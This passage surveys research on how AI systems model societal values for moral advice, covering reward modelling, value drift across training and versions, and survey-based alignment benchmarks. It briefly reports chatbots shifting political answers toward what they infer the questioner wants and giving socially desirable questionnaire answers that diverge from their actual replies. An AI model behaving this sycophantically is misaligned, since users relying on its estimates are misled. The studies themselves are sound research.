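Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average judgement as the correct one. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate, because the ox has a weight that someone can check. They deny that morality works this way, and point out that in parts of Europe a majority holds hostile views of Roma people. Societies revise such views through argument and dissent, and nobody can argue with a model that gives verdicts without reasons. Even a perfectly accurate model would only mimic the judgements of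 the people who supplied its data, as they stood at the time. The data also mixed morality with other matters. For instance, Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is a health warning.

Talat and colleagues conclude that such systems are "unsafe at any accuracy". I find that persuasive for a machine that gives bare verdicts, especially if people treat public opinion as an authority, but less so for an adviser that estimates how many employees would object to a silent recording. That number is a fact about the world, like the weight of the ox. Delphi couldn't provide it because its makers had trained it to produce one judgement per situation.

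### Learning and correcting judgements about kidneys

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a system for a single kind of decision. Unlike Delphi, which covered almost any everyday act and gave no reasons, this system makes its reasons visible. The public's judgements are corrected before anyone relies on them. The paper's example is a surgeon who wakes at 3 a.m. to learn that a donor has died, and has minutes to decide which patient gets the kidney. The surgeon is groggy, hasn't reviewed the charts and probably likes some patients more than others.

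Researchers first survey the public and medical staff about which features of patients should and should not affect the choice. They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers and add features that ethicists consider important, then ask new participants to check the list. In early results, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. The vast majority ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth. Participants disagreed about criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants.

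Next, participants choose between pairs of invented patients whose features conflict. One patient might have waited longer, while the other has three children. Participants can also choose to flip a coin, which shows when they see no important difference. These choices are necessary because people are better at naming relevant features than at saying how much each should count. A machine-learning program then models each person's judgements, and researchers can combine the individual models into one for a group.

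Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible patients and more than 500,000 pairs, so researchers can ask about only a small, informative selection. The effect of one feature can also depend on another. Having five children might count in a patient's favour, but not if a court has convicted him of abusing them. People's answers to the same question can also change from one day to the next.

Up to this point the system would predict what people actually say. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want it to predict what they *would* say if they were informed, rational and impartial, which would make it a stand-in for Firth's ideal observer. They suggest a test for each source of error:

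- **Ignorance:** researchers give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change.
- **Confusion:** they vary the number of features, for example from three to nine, and look for features that gain weight only when there is too much to follow.
- **Bias:** they hide features such as race that participants themselves consider irrelevant, then check whether equally suitable patients of different races have the same chance of a kidney. This check matters because a postcode, for example, can reveal race indirectly.

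The surgeon would still decide, but would have reason to think again or consult a colleague if the corrected model, trained on the surgeon's own past judgements, disagreed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that even an ideal observer's judgement is only evidence of what is right.

Their method needs less data than Delphi's because participants have already named the relevant features, and unlike Delphi's, it can show which features led to a prediction. But as of 2021, nobody had fully tested the planned corrections. It is hard to tell whether a participant is confused or sincerely believes that a feature matters more in some contexts. The procedure also removes only the biases that participants recognise. In a society where nearly everyone thought that wealthy patients deserved priority, the survey would list wealth as a relevant feature and the correction would leave it in place.

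### Preference comparisons

Companies can't run a separate survey for every moral question that users might ask. They instead collect preference comparisons and train a reward model to score answers. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the model predicts that the probability of someone choosing A is

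P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where e is about 2.718. With equal scores, *d* is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A scores one point higher, e⁻¹ is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%.

Training reverses this calculation, working from people's choices to scores. Developers adjust the reward model to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made, a procedure that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on the score gaps. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the best fit is a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding ten points to every answer's score wouldn't change them. A high score therefore shows only that people would probably prefer an answer to the alternatives, not that the answer is good.

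Suppose that answer A tells a manager to announce a recording and answer B tells her not to bother. Half of the people comparing the answers are office staff, and half are managers:

| Who compares the answers | Share choosing A | Score gap that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 95% | 2.94 |
| Managers | 51% | 0.04 |
| Everyone together | 73% | 0.99 |

A single reward model trained on all the choices learns the bottom row. It would learn the same gap if 73% of staff and 73% of managers had chosen A. The model doesn't capture that staff were nearly unanimous while managers were evenly split, and collecting a million more anonymous choices between A and B wouldn't change that.

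Learning from people's choices between pairs of answers has a known limit, which is that it doesn't distinguish between the people choosing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the method assumes that a single score determines preferences and that it makes no difference who is choosing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the different types of people behind them, and that identifying those types requires rankings of at least three answers. A ranking helps because it contains several judgements by one person, so researchers can see which opinions go together.

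Recording who made each choice should help for the same reason. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) discusses a partial remedy that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. Developers could tell from a wide range that people disagree about A, but not that the disagreement is between staff and managers. Some researchers go further and train a reward model for each user.

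People also choose answers for reasons unrelated to their moral values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one even when it is wrong.

The reward model also has leanings of its own, because developers usually build it from a language model already trained on general text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom", while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

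Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical comparisons to isolate the cause of the difference. It shrank early in training and then levelled off. Using more comparisons helped, and about 100,000 reduced it substantially. But a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000, and a pair of reward models trained by another team with a different method differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Two companies could therefore ask the same people the same questions and end up with different value models. However, one-word answers are a crude test, and the study doesn't show how much the difference would change a paragraph of advice.

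### Observed behaviour

People's actions can reveal values that they don't mention in surveys. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program observes someone's behaviour and works out what reward the person seems to be pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the designer supplies the reward and the program finds the behaviour. Ng and Russell recognised that behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because a person who cared about nothing would have no reason to act differently.

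Many later versions assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. The formula is then almost the same as Bradley and Terry's:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵝᵈ)

Here *d* is how much more the person values A than B, and β is how reliably she acts on her values. Suppose a manager announces 73% of her recordings. The product of β and *d* must be about 1. She may have a mild preference for announcing and act on it reliably (β = 2, *d* = 0.5), or a strong preference and a poor memory (β = 0.5, *d* = 2). If β is negative, she prefers silence but usually does the opposite of what she wants.

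Nothing in her behaviour rules out that last case, though it sounds absurd. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this result in 2018 and showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The program needs some assumption about how people fall short of their values, and it can't learn that assumption from behaviour alone. An adviser can get around this more easily than a robot that can only watch, because it can ask the manager whether she forgot.

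*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues, describes a game between a person and a machine. Both succeed to the extent that the person gets what she values, but only she knows what that is. This gives the machine a reason to ask questions and the person a reason to act in ways that teach it.

A small calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose an adviser doesn't know whether a manager cares more about a complete record or about her team's comfort. Advice is worth 1 if it suits her priority and −1 if it doesn't, and asking her subtracts 0.1 because it tries her patience. If the adviser considers the two priorities equally likely, guessing is worth 0 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. Guessing is better only when the adviser is more than 95% sure of her priority.

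This works well for the user's own values, but the original game has only one person, who knows what she wants and whose values don't change. No single member of a society can answer for the rest, and the manager can only estimate what her staff value.

### Which training stage sets the values a model expresses

Developers train a chatbot on several of these sources in turn, and later training can strengthen or undo the effects of earlier training. After general training, they usually have the model imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then adjust it with preference comparisons. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked four small Llama and Qwen models through these two stages. The title refers to model drift, which is change in the values a model expresses, rather than change in what a population values.

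Researchers put together 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, they had each model they studied answer every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or was neutral. This is a rough measure of values, since two people can oppose a policy for different reasons.

Supervised fine-tuning had large and rapid effects. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15. Developers usually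 choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, but the models also picked up opinions from them, which in WildChat's case were largely those of an older chatbot.

Training on preference comparisons changed models' stances less than supervised fine-tuning did, and the earlier stances mostly survived. Bhatia and colleagues applied three training methods to two popular sets of comparisons and report "minimal to no" change. That description is too strong for climate change, where one method made the WildChat-trained Llama model 27 points more supportive. On abortion, though, training on one of the sets moved none of the same model's stances by more than 13 points.

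Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the comparisons contained too little disagreement about values, since the preferred and rejected answers often differed only in style or tone. They tested this by generating opposed answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, the results on immigration depended on the method:

| Training method | Change in support |
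|---|---|
| PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model | 0 points |
| SimPO, which requires a set margin between the two answers | +15 points |
| DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model | +53 points |

When the researchers marked the answers opposing immigration as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward that position, because the model had rarely opposed immigration before. Comparisons can therefore change a model's values, but the change depends on how the two answers differ, which method the developers use and what the model has already learned.

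*Value Drifts* leaves out general training, which other experiments suggest has lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on different material about AI systems. Those trained on more positive accounts remained better behaved even after identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons. That result concerns AI systems' own behavior, so it may not apply to opinions about workplace recording. Yu and colleagues found that later training adjusted moral patterns already formed during general training. It sharpened the separation for care in one Llama model and weakened all five concerns in a Qwen model of similar size.

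Later training can also damage values that nobody meant to change. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on texts about compassion, then trained one version further in general helpfulness and another in computer programming. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the programming version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version.

These results bear on how a company updates an outdated value model. Suppose the share of people who object to silent recording has risen from 40% to 70%, and the company collects thousands of new comparisons to catch up. If both answers in every pair recommend announcing the recording and differ only in politeness, the comparisons can't capture this change. The company would need pairs in which one answer recommends announcing the recording and the other doesn't. It would also have to check its example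 conversations, because any written by an older chatbot could teach the new model the attitudes the company is trying to replace.

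## How closely present systems match what people value

The usual way to check whether a retrained chatbot has caught up with public opinion is to give it survey questions and compare its answers with the respondents' answers. These comparisons measure how accurately the model represents a society's views, but they are weaker evidence about the advice it would give, for example to a manager who asks about recording her meeting.

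### Scoring a model against a survey

Many researchers use the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, work, politics and family since 1981. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with people in 66 countries. They selected 144 questions of opinion and had each model estimate what share of people would choose each answer. They then scored the estimates with a measure that Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had introduced in 2023:

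score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps people would have to move along the scale for their real answers to match the model's estimate. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

With two answers, W is the difference between the estimated and true shares of people choosing either one. If a model estimates that 40% of people object to silent recording and the true figure is 70%, W is 0.3 and the score is 0.7. On a longer scale, misplacing people by one answer lowers the score less than misplacing them by several. Suppose 10% of people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 40% disagree and 20% strongly disagree, while the model estimates 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. Then W is 0.4, and the score is 1 − 0.4/3, or about 0.87.

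GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had the highest average, 0.862. On a yes-or-no question, that average would correspond to an error of about 14 percentage points.

Scores like this look impressive partly because even poor guesses score fairly well. Someone who answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question could never score below 0.5. Liu and colleagues provide a more demanding comparison by scoring the average of all the countries' answers as if it were a model's prediction for each country. That average fitted most countries better than DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model, did. GPT-3.5, Aya-23 and DeepSeek-V3 didn't beat it in any country.

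### Countries and languages

DeepSeek-R1 fitted the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best, and Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) worst. It didn't fit China especially well, although a Chinese company built it. Liu and colleagues suspect the pattern arises because so much online text is in English and Spanish. But Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly high, so the amount of text in a language can't be the whole explanation.

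Asking questions in the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries, eight models and three ways of prompting. In China, the models' average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. It reached 0.877 when the researchers also told the models to answer as Chinese people and showed them five real sets of Chinese survey results. Using the local language is less precise where many countries share it, because a question in Spanish may produce the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world when the user wants to know about Uruguay.

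### Whether models hold outdated values

Liu and colleagues tested whether models' values are out of date, using 75 questions that appeared in three rounds of the survey (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both came closest to the latest round, even though much of a model's training text is old. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the people who grade answers during fine-tuning hold contemporary views and because the internet contains more recent opinion than old.

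This is good evidence against the claim that chatbots repeat the values of an earlier generation. They could still be several years behind, because the time steps are too coarse to rule that out. The latest round ended three years before GPT-5's release, and a model that reflected the values of 2019 would still match that round better than the other two. In the recording example, the share of people who object rises from 40% to 70% in four years, and that entire change would fit within the latest round.

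The test also leaves out the subjects on which a model is most likely to be out of date. All 75 questions appeared in all three rounds, so they must have existed by 2009, and none could concern an AI tool that summarises meetings. An average over 75 questions could also obscure a large error on a subject where opinion had changed quickly.

Two details of the method weaken the result further. According to the appendix to the 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues used the latest round (2017–2022) to choose which countries to include, keeping those that a model fitted about as well as the global average did. This tends to favour that round. They also told models to answer from their understanding of "how humans may respond", without naming a year. The study therefore tested which period a model describes when asked about people in general, which may differ from the period whose values influence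 its advice.

To measure staleness directly, researchers would need to compare a model's answers with those from a survey taken when its training data ended and from later surveys that repeated the same questions. If they kept the same version of the model, any growing gap would come from changes in people's answers.

### Differences within a country

A national average can hide large disagreements between groups. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) looked for these in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 of the survey's questions in English, repeating each question 20 times. They then compared each model's most common answer with every respondent's answer. To score a respondent on a question, they divided the distance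 between the two answers by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1.

Average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but the ranking of models is hard to trust because a model that picks middle answers can appear to represent people better than one that picks answers toward either end. If a fifth of respondents choose each point on a five-point scale, a model that always picks the middle scores 0.76, while one that always picks an end scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest averages, and both tended to answer in the middle.

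Comparisons between groups are more informative, because each group faces the same model answers. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups simply chose more extreme answers and concluded that this didn't explain their main findings. They averaged the differences across the ten models:

| Groups compared | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
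| People most and least comfortable on their income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

The models matched the first group in each row more closely. A difference of 0.09 is a little under half a step on a five-point question, which is small for one question but large for an average over dozens. The models also matched people with more education and white-collar jobs more closely. Religious differences may come partly from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, which most models either refused to answer or answered in favour of equal rights. However, the models matched people on farms or in the countryside better than city dwellers, which does not fit the picture of models that reflect the views of the urban elite.

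*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) found that six models, including GPT-3.5, generally leaned towards the values of younger people, particularly in the United States. In the newer models that Wightman and colleagues tested, the direction of this lean depends on the model. Averaged together, the newer models fit both the youngest and the oldest people relatively badly.

Wightman and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in individual scores they could predict. A person's country accounted for 7% to 28%, depending on the model, and 15 personal characteristics such as age, religion and occupation together accounted for about as much or somewhat less. Combined, country and characteristics accounted for 28% to 43%. More than half of the variation was therefore between people who were alike in these categories. The same chatbot may fit one Swedish nurse much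 better than another of the same age and income, so an adviser with accurate averages for every group could still be wrong about a particular team of eight.

How much country mattered also depended on what the researchers counted as a value. When they repeated the analysis with 21 questions about abstract values, such as how much a person resembles someone who cares about a given goal, country explained much less for most models. As in the dispute over the polluting factory, people in different countries may share a value but disagree about what it requires.

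### Adapting to a user, playing a person and forecasting

Models can also give different answers depending on why someone mentions a country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages. In separate prompts, they told the model that the user was from a country, as in "I am from Jordan," told it to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked it how someone from Jordan would answer.

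For each prompt, they measured how much closer the model's answer moved to the real national results than its default answer in English. Negative numbers mean that it moved further away:

| Model | Adapting to a user | Playing a person | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

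Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, for which the choice of prompt made almost no difference. It reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the human results, initially about 0.34, by roughly a fifth. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because the models gave only one answer to each question, which can't match a population that splits 70 to 30.

The improvement was greatest where countries clearly differ. Forecasts improved most on questions about God, but improved little or got worse on questions about trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. Forecasts for Jordan, Egypt, India and China moved much closer to the real results, but those for Britain, Canada and the United States barely did, and Qwen's became less accurate. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large cultural contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries. A manager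 whose staff differ subtly from the national average would need those fine distinctions.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Wedgwood and colleagues found that translation alone did little to improve the match. It improved the match slightly for one model and worsened it for the other three. The results may differ because the studies asked for different things. Liu and colleagues asked how people would respond, and the use of Chinese is a clue that those people are Chinese. Wedgwood and colleagues asked for the model's own view, and the user's language is a weaker reason to change that view.

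An ordinary request for advice most resembles the first column of the table, where the user mentions where she is from and asks a question. Three of the four models used less of what they had learned about a country in that case than when asked for a forecast. Developers might therefore improve an adviser by having it first predict, as a separate step, how the affected people would react, and then write its advice.

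### From survey answers to advice

A survey question comes with fixed options and no background, and a model may treat it as a test. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, examined how much this matters, using 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the person asking, six models gave answers closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

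The models seem to have answered as if the anonymous questioner were a researcher with liberal views. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on 30 of the most divisive questions, 75% of the time they picked the one that Democrats favour. Standard survey scores may therefore describe how a model answers an imagined academic. This is a serious limitation for moral advice, because a manager who needs to know what her staff think may get an answer shifted towards what the adviser expects her to think.

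A model's questionnaire answers also poorly predict which replies it favours. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, studied eight open models using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and benevolence. They ranked the values for each model twice, first by its questionnaire answers and then by the probability it assigned to different replies to real requests, including letters to the advice column Dear Abby. Earlier tests with people had established which values each reply expressed.

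Two questionnaires produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between questionnaires and replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with, so the replies weren't simply a bad test. A letter about a difficult mother-in-law doesn't make it obvious which value is being measured, but Song and colleagues found that the questionnaire items do, so a model can recognise the value and give the socially desirable answer.

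In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in people. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value. The correlation between stated values and choices was about 0.3 for ten models and 0.4 for 47 Americans. People's survey answers are therefore also an imperfect guide to their choices, and a model that matched those answers perfectly could still misjudge how a manager's staff would act.

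On average, the models chose much as people did, with a correlation of 0.99 between the models' average priorities and the participants'. But individual people differed far more than the models did. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99. A second chatbot would therefore have had almost the same priorities as the first, even if one came from an American company and the other from a Chinese one. These correlations compare only ten averages per person or model, so two models could still differ on a particular dilemma.

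*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports the same weakness in moral advice. On detailed real dilemmas, models agreed with people's judgements when most people agreed, but didn't capture the range of views when people were divided. The models also explained their judgements with a narrower set of values than people did. A prompt that encouraged them to consider more values substantially reduced the gap. An adviser with this weakness would do best on questions where most people agree, which few people need help with. On the question of silent recording, it would be least reliable around the second year, when 55% of people object and 45% don't.

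### Model drift between versions

Survey scores describe particular versions of a model, and companies have already replaced many of the versions in these studies. *Changing Tunes* put the same 200 questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and came from real changes in regulation. The answers stayed mostly neutral, but over time they moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts were larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with the release of a new version.

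That timing suggests a cause other than public opinion, which rarely shifts abruptly when a company updates its software. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, conversations meant to teach a model to follow instructions also changed its stance on immigration, which shows how an update could have this effect. Some drift could still reflect public opinion, because a chatbot that searches the web can pick up changes in the news.

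Other evidence points to system updates as a cause of changes in chatbots' judgments. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots daily in the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, when political news was changing quickly. For most chatbots, scores for presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given one day apart. For Mistral's chatbot, the difference grew from 0.67 points over one day to about 1.0 over 25 days, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month.

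Model drift makes it harder to tell whether a value model is out of date. Suppose a chatbot correctly estimates at launch that 40% of people object to silent recording. Two years later, 55% object and the current version estimates 33%, which is 22 points too low. Fifteen of those points come from the change in public opinion and seven from the change in the chatbot. Drift can also hide a failure to keep up with the public. If an unrelated update had happened to raise the estimate to 55%, a survey would have shown a perfect match, and the company might have concluded that its methods for tracking public opinion were working.

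Separating the two requires a record of earlier versions' answers, which outsiders often can't reconstruct. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with its successor Grok 4.3 and found that they differed in which users they gave opinions to. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved Grok 3's answers in February 2026, since nobody could question Grok 3 by the time of the study. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that researchers question chatbots on a wide range of topics every day or week and save the answers, because they can't know which ones they will need later.

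## What an inaccurate or outdated value model does to advice

Whether an error in a value model leads to bad advice depends on what the adviser uses the estimate for and how close the decision is. Advice can therefore be good despite a large error, or bad because of an error of a few points.

### How an error reaches the advice

When an adviser treats society's values as one of the circumstances of a decision, an error in its value model leads to a wrong forecast of how people will react. The adviser tells the manager that most of her staff won't mind a silent recording, but then half of them complain, so she at least learns that the forecast was wrong.

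Errors in using people's values as evidence are harder to notice. Suppose an adviser treats 60% acceptance of silent recording as a sign that it is harmless. Condorcet's majority of 101 independent people was right about 84% of the time. If they instead copied their opinions from five newspapers, each with about 20 readers and each right 55% of the time, there would be only five independent judgements, and the majority would be right about 59% of the time. An adviser that only counted how many people agreed would treat this weak evidence as strong.

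When an adviser defers to the public, the only justification for its default is that the public accepts it. In the invented society, a chatbot that still approved of silent recording after two years would be following a majority that no longer existed. The company couldn't defend the advice as right, because it had never claimed that it was.

### Errors of population, averaging, wording and date

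Suppose that 55% of people in the society now object to silent recording. A value model could mislead the manager in several ways:

| Error | How it could arise | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Most of the data came from managers | 30% |
| Averaging | The estimate is right for the country, but her staff are nurses, 80% of whom object | 55% |
| Question wording | The survey asked about "automatic notes" and didn't mention recording | 25% |
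| Date | The data are two years old | 40% |

New data would correct only the last error. A company that surveyed the same managers every month with the same question would have a current figure that was still wrong.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found errors of both population and averaging. They asked four leading models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a funeral, and compared the estimates with survey ratings. When they named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, which was the second-closest match for the fourth. A user elsewhere who doesn't mention her country may therefore get advice based on a chatbot's estimate of American norms.

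When the researchers named the society, the models estimated differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in those behaviors, than on talking or reading a newspaper. The survey is an imperfect benchmark because it relied mainly on students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study of the United States alone, in which models estimated everyday norms better than most human participants did. An American manager would probably get better advice than one comparing offices in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, since none of the four models reproduced the difference between those two countries.

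Averaging also hides disagreement within a country. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the demographic profiles of 978 survey respondents and found that the models' answers were less diverse than the respondents'.

Wording can distort the answer to a user's question as well as the survey behind a value model. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also depended on whether the question made "yes" or "no" the natural reply. The manager might get different advice by asking "Should I tell them?" than by asking "Is it fine not to tell them?"

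*The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses the term "temporal bias" for the error of being out of date. This bias can leave a system with an outdated fact, such as the name of a former president, or an outdated attitude, such as an old assumption about gender roles. Users can look up who is president, but they have no equally simple way to check whether an attitude is out of date.

### The age of a value model

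Staleness is the part of a value model's error that comes from changes in people's values since its data were gathered. To calculate it, one needs the model's age:

age = delay between data collection and release + time in service

In the recording example, the share of people who object rises by 7.5 percentage points a year. If the adviser's makers take a year to turn their data into a product, its estimate is already 7.5 points too low on the day of release. A year later, the data are two years old, and the estimate is still 40% when the true figure is 55%. The adviser starts to get the majority view wrong four months after release, when the data are 16 months old and the true share passes 50%.

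If a company replaces its model at regular intervals, the average age of the model's data is the delay before release plus half the time the model is in service. With a delay of one year and a new model every two years, the average age is two years and the average error is 15 points. Either releasing a new model every year or cutting the delay to six months would alone reduce the error to about 11 points. More frequent releases don't shorten the delay, so a company that released a new model every day using year-old data would still be 7.5 points behind.

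A real chatbot's training data has no single age, because the general text may be years older than the preference comparisons used in fine-tuning. The calculation also assumes that public opinion changes at a steady rate and that the chatbot's advice doesn't influence it.

### Advice that survives the error

An error in an estimate changes a recommendation only if the point at which the advice would change lies between the estimate and the truth. If the manager's eight staff resemble a random draw from the population, the two-year-old model has very different effects on different questions:

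| Question | Using the old figure (40%) | Using the true figure (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that at least one of the eight objects? | 98% | 99.8% |
| How likely is it that at least five of them object? | 17% | 48% |
| How likely is it that one particular person objects? | 40% | 55% |

The advice to announce the recording still holds, because it takes one sentence and somebody will almost certainly object if she says nothing. An assurance that at least half of the team won't mind is no longer justified, because that is fairly likely on the old figure but only slightly more likely than not on the true one.

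Suppose she has already recorded a conversation with one new colleague. The recording is her only set of notes, so she decides to delete it only if he is more likely than not to object. She would keep the file if she relied on the old figure, but delete it if she had the true one. She could also ask him, which is good advice whatever the survey results are.

A company's default is fragile if it follows the majority, and much less fragile if people would choose it from behind the veil of ignorance. A survey's age matters most if people have since changed their minds because they learned something, as the old answers don't reflect that knowledge. If a television drama changed their minds, the old survey may be a better guide than a newer one to what is right, though a worse guide to how the staff will react.

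### How quickly attitudes change

Repeated surveys show how much an outdated value model matters in practice. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of surveys that put the same question to people in the same country in different years. It covers 10,360 pairs from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022 and measures the change in each on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.15 means 15% of people have moved from one answer to the other.

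About a quarter of the pairs barely changed, scoring 0.03 or less. Just over half changed moderately, 18% scored between 0.10 and 0.20, and only 4% scored 0.20 or more. The gap between surveys varies from a few years to decades, so these scores show total change and not speed. Individual cases give a better idea of the pace:

| View | Earlier survey | Later survey | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
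| France: we worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs | 47% (2010) | 17% (2020) | −2.9 points |
| Bangladesh: army rule is a good way to govern | 7% (1996) | 39% (2018) | +1.5 points |
| United States: there is strong conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs | 49% (1987) | 53% (1992) | +0.8 points |

A two-year-old value model would be wrong by about six points in France, three in Bangladesh and less than two in the United States. Opinion changes much faster in the invented recording example, where it rises 30 points in four years. That would put it among the 4% of pairs that changed most, many of which probably took far longer. Opinion about a new technology may well change unusually fast because people start with little experience of it, but on most long-standing moral questions a two-year delay would matter less than an error about the population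 or the wording. The yearly averages could also hide a sudden jump, since most of the change in Bangladesh, for instance, might have come in a short period between the surveys.

The Bangladeshi figures also show why a value model needs to record the whole distribution of answers. "Very bad" was the most common answer about army rule in both years, although its share fell from 70% to 39%. A model that recorded only the most common answer would not have shown the change.

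### Whether models follow the change

Saha and colleagues then asked six models to predict the percentages for both years in each pair. They kept only the questions on which a model had shown some knowledge of the country, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for a failure to follow change. Where opinion had moved at least moderately, both of a model's predictions were closer to one year's real answers than to the other's in 80% to 87% of cases. For example, a Llama model gave similar predictions for Canadian attitudes to abortion in 1999 and 2022, although those attitudes had changed markedly.

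A model that predicts stable opinions well may do badly on changing ones. On questions about democracy, the models predicted both years accurately in 71% of the stable pairs but in only 17% of the pairs with large changes. They did better on family life, where they usually got the direction of large changes right even when they underestimated the size.

When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the best match for the models' predictions in only 46% to 48% of cases. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the latest round of the World Values Survey, but they averaged over 75 questions. Both results can be true, because a model can be closest to the latest round on average while matching an earlier year on many individual questions. A moral adviser answers one question at a time, so the newer result is more relevant to advice.

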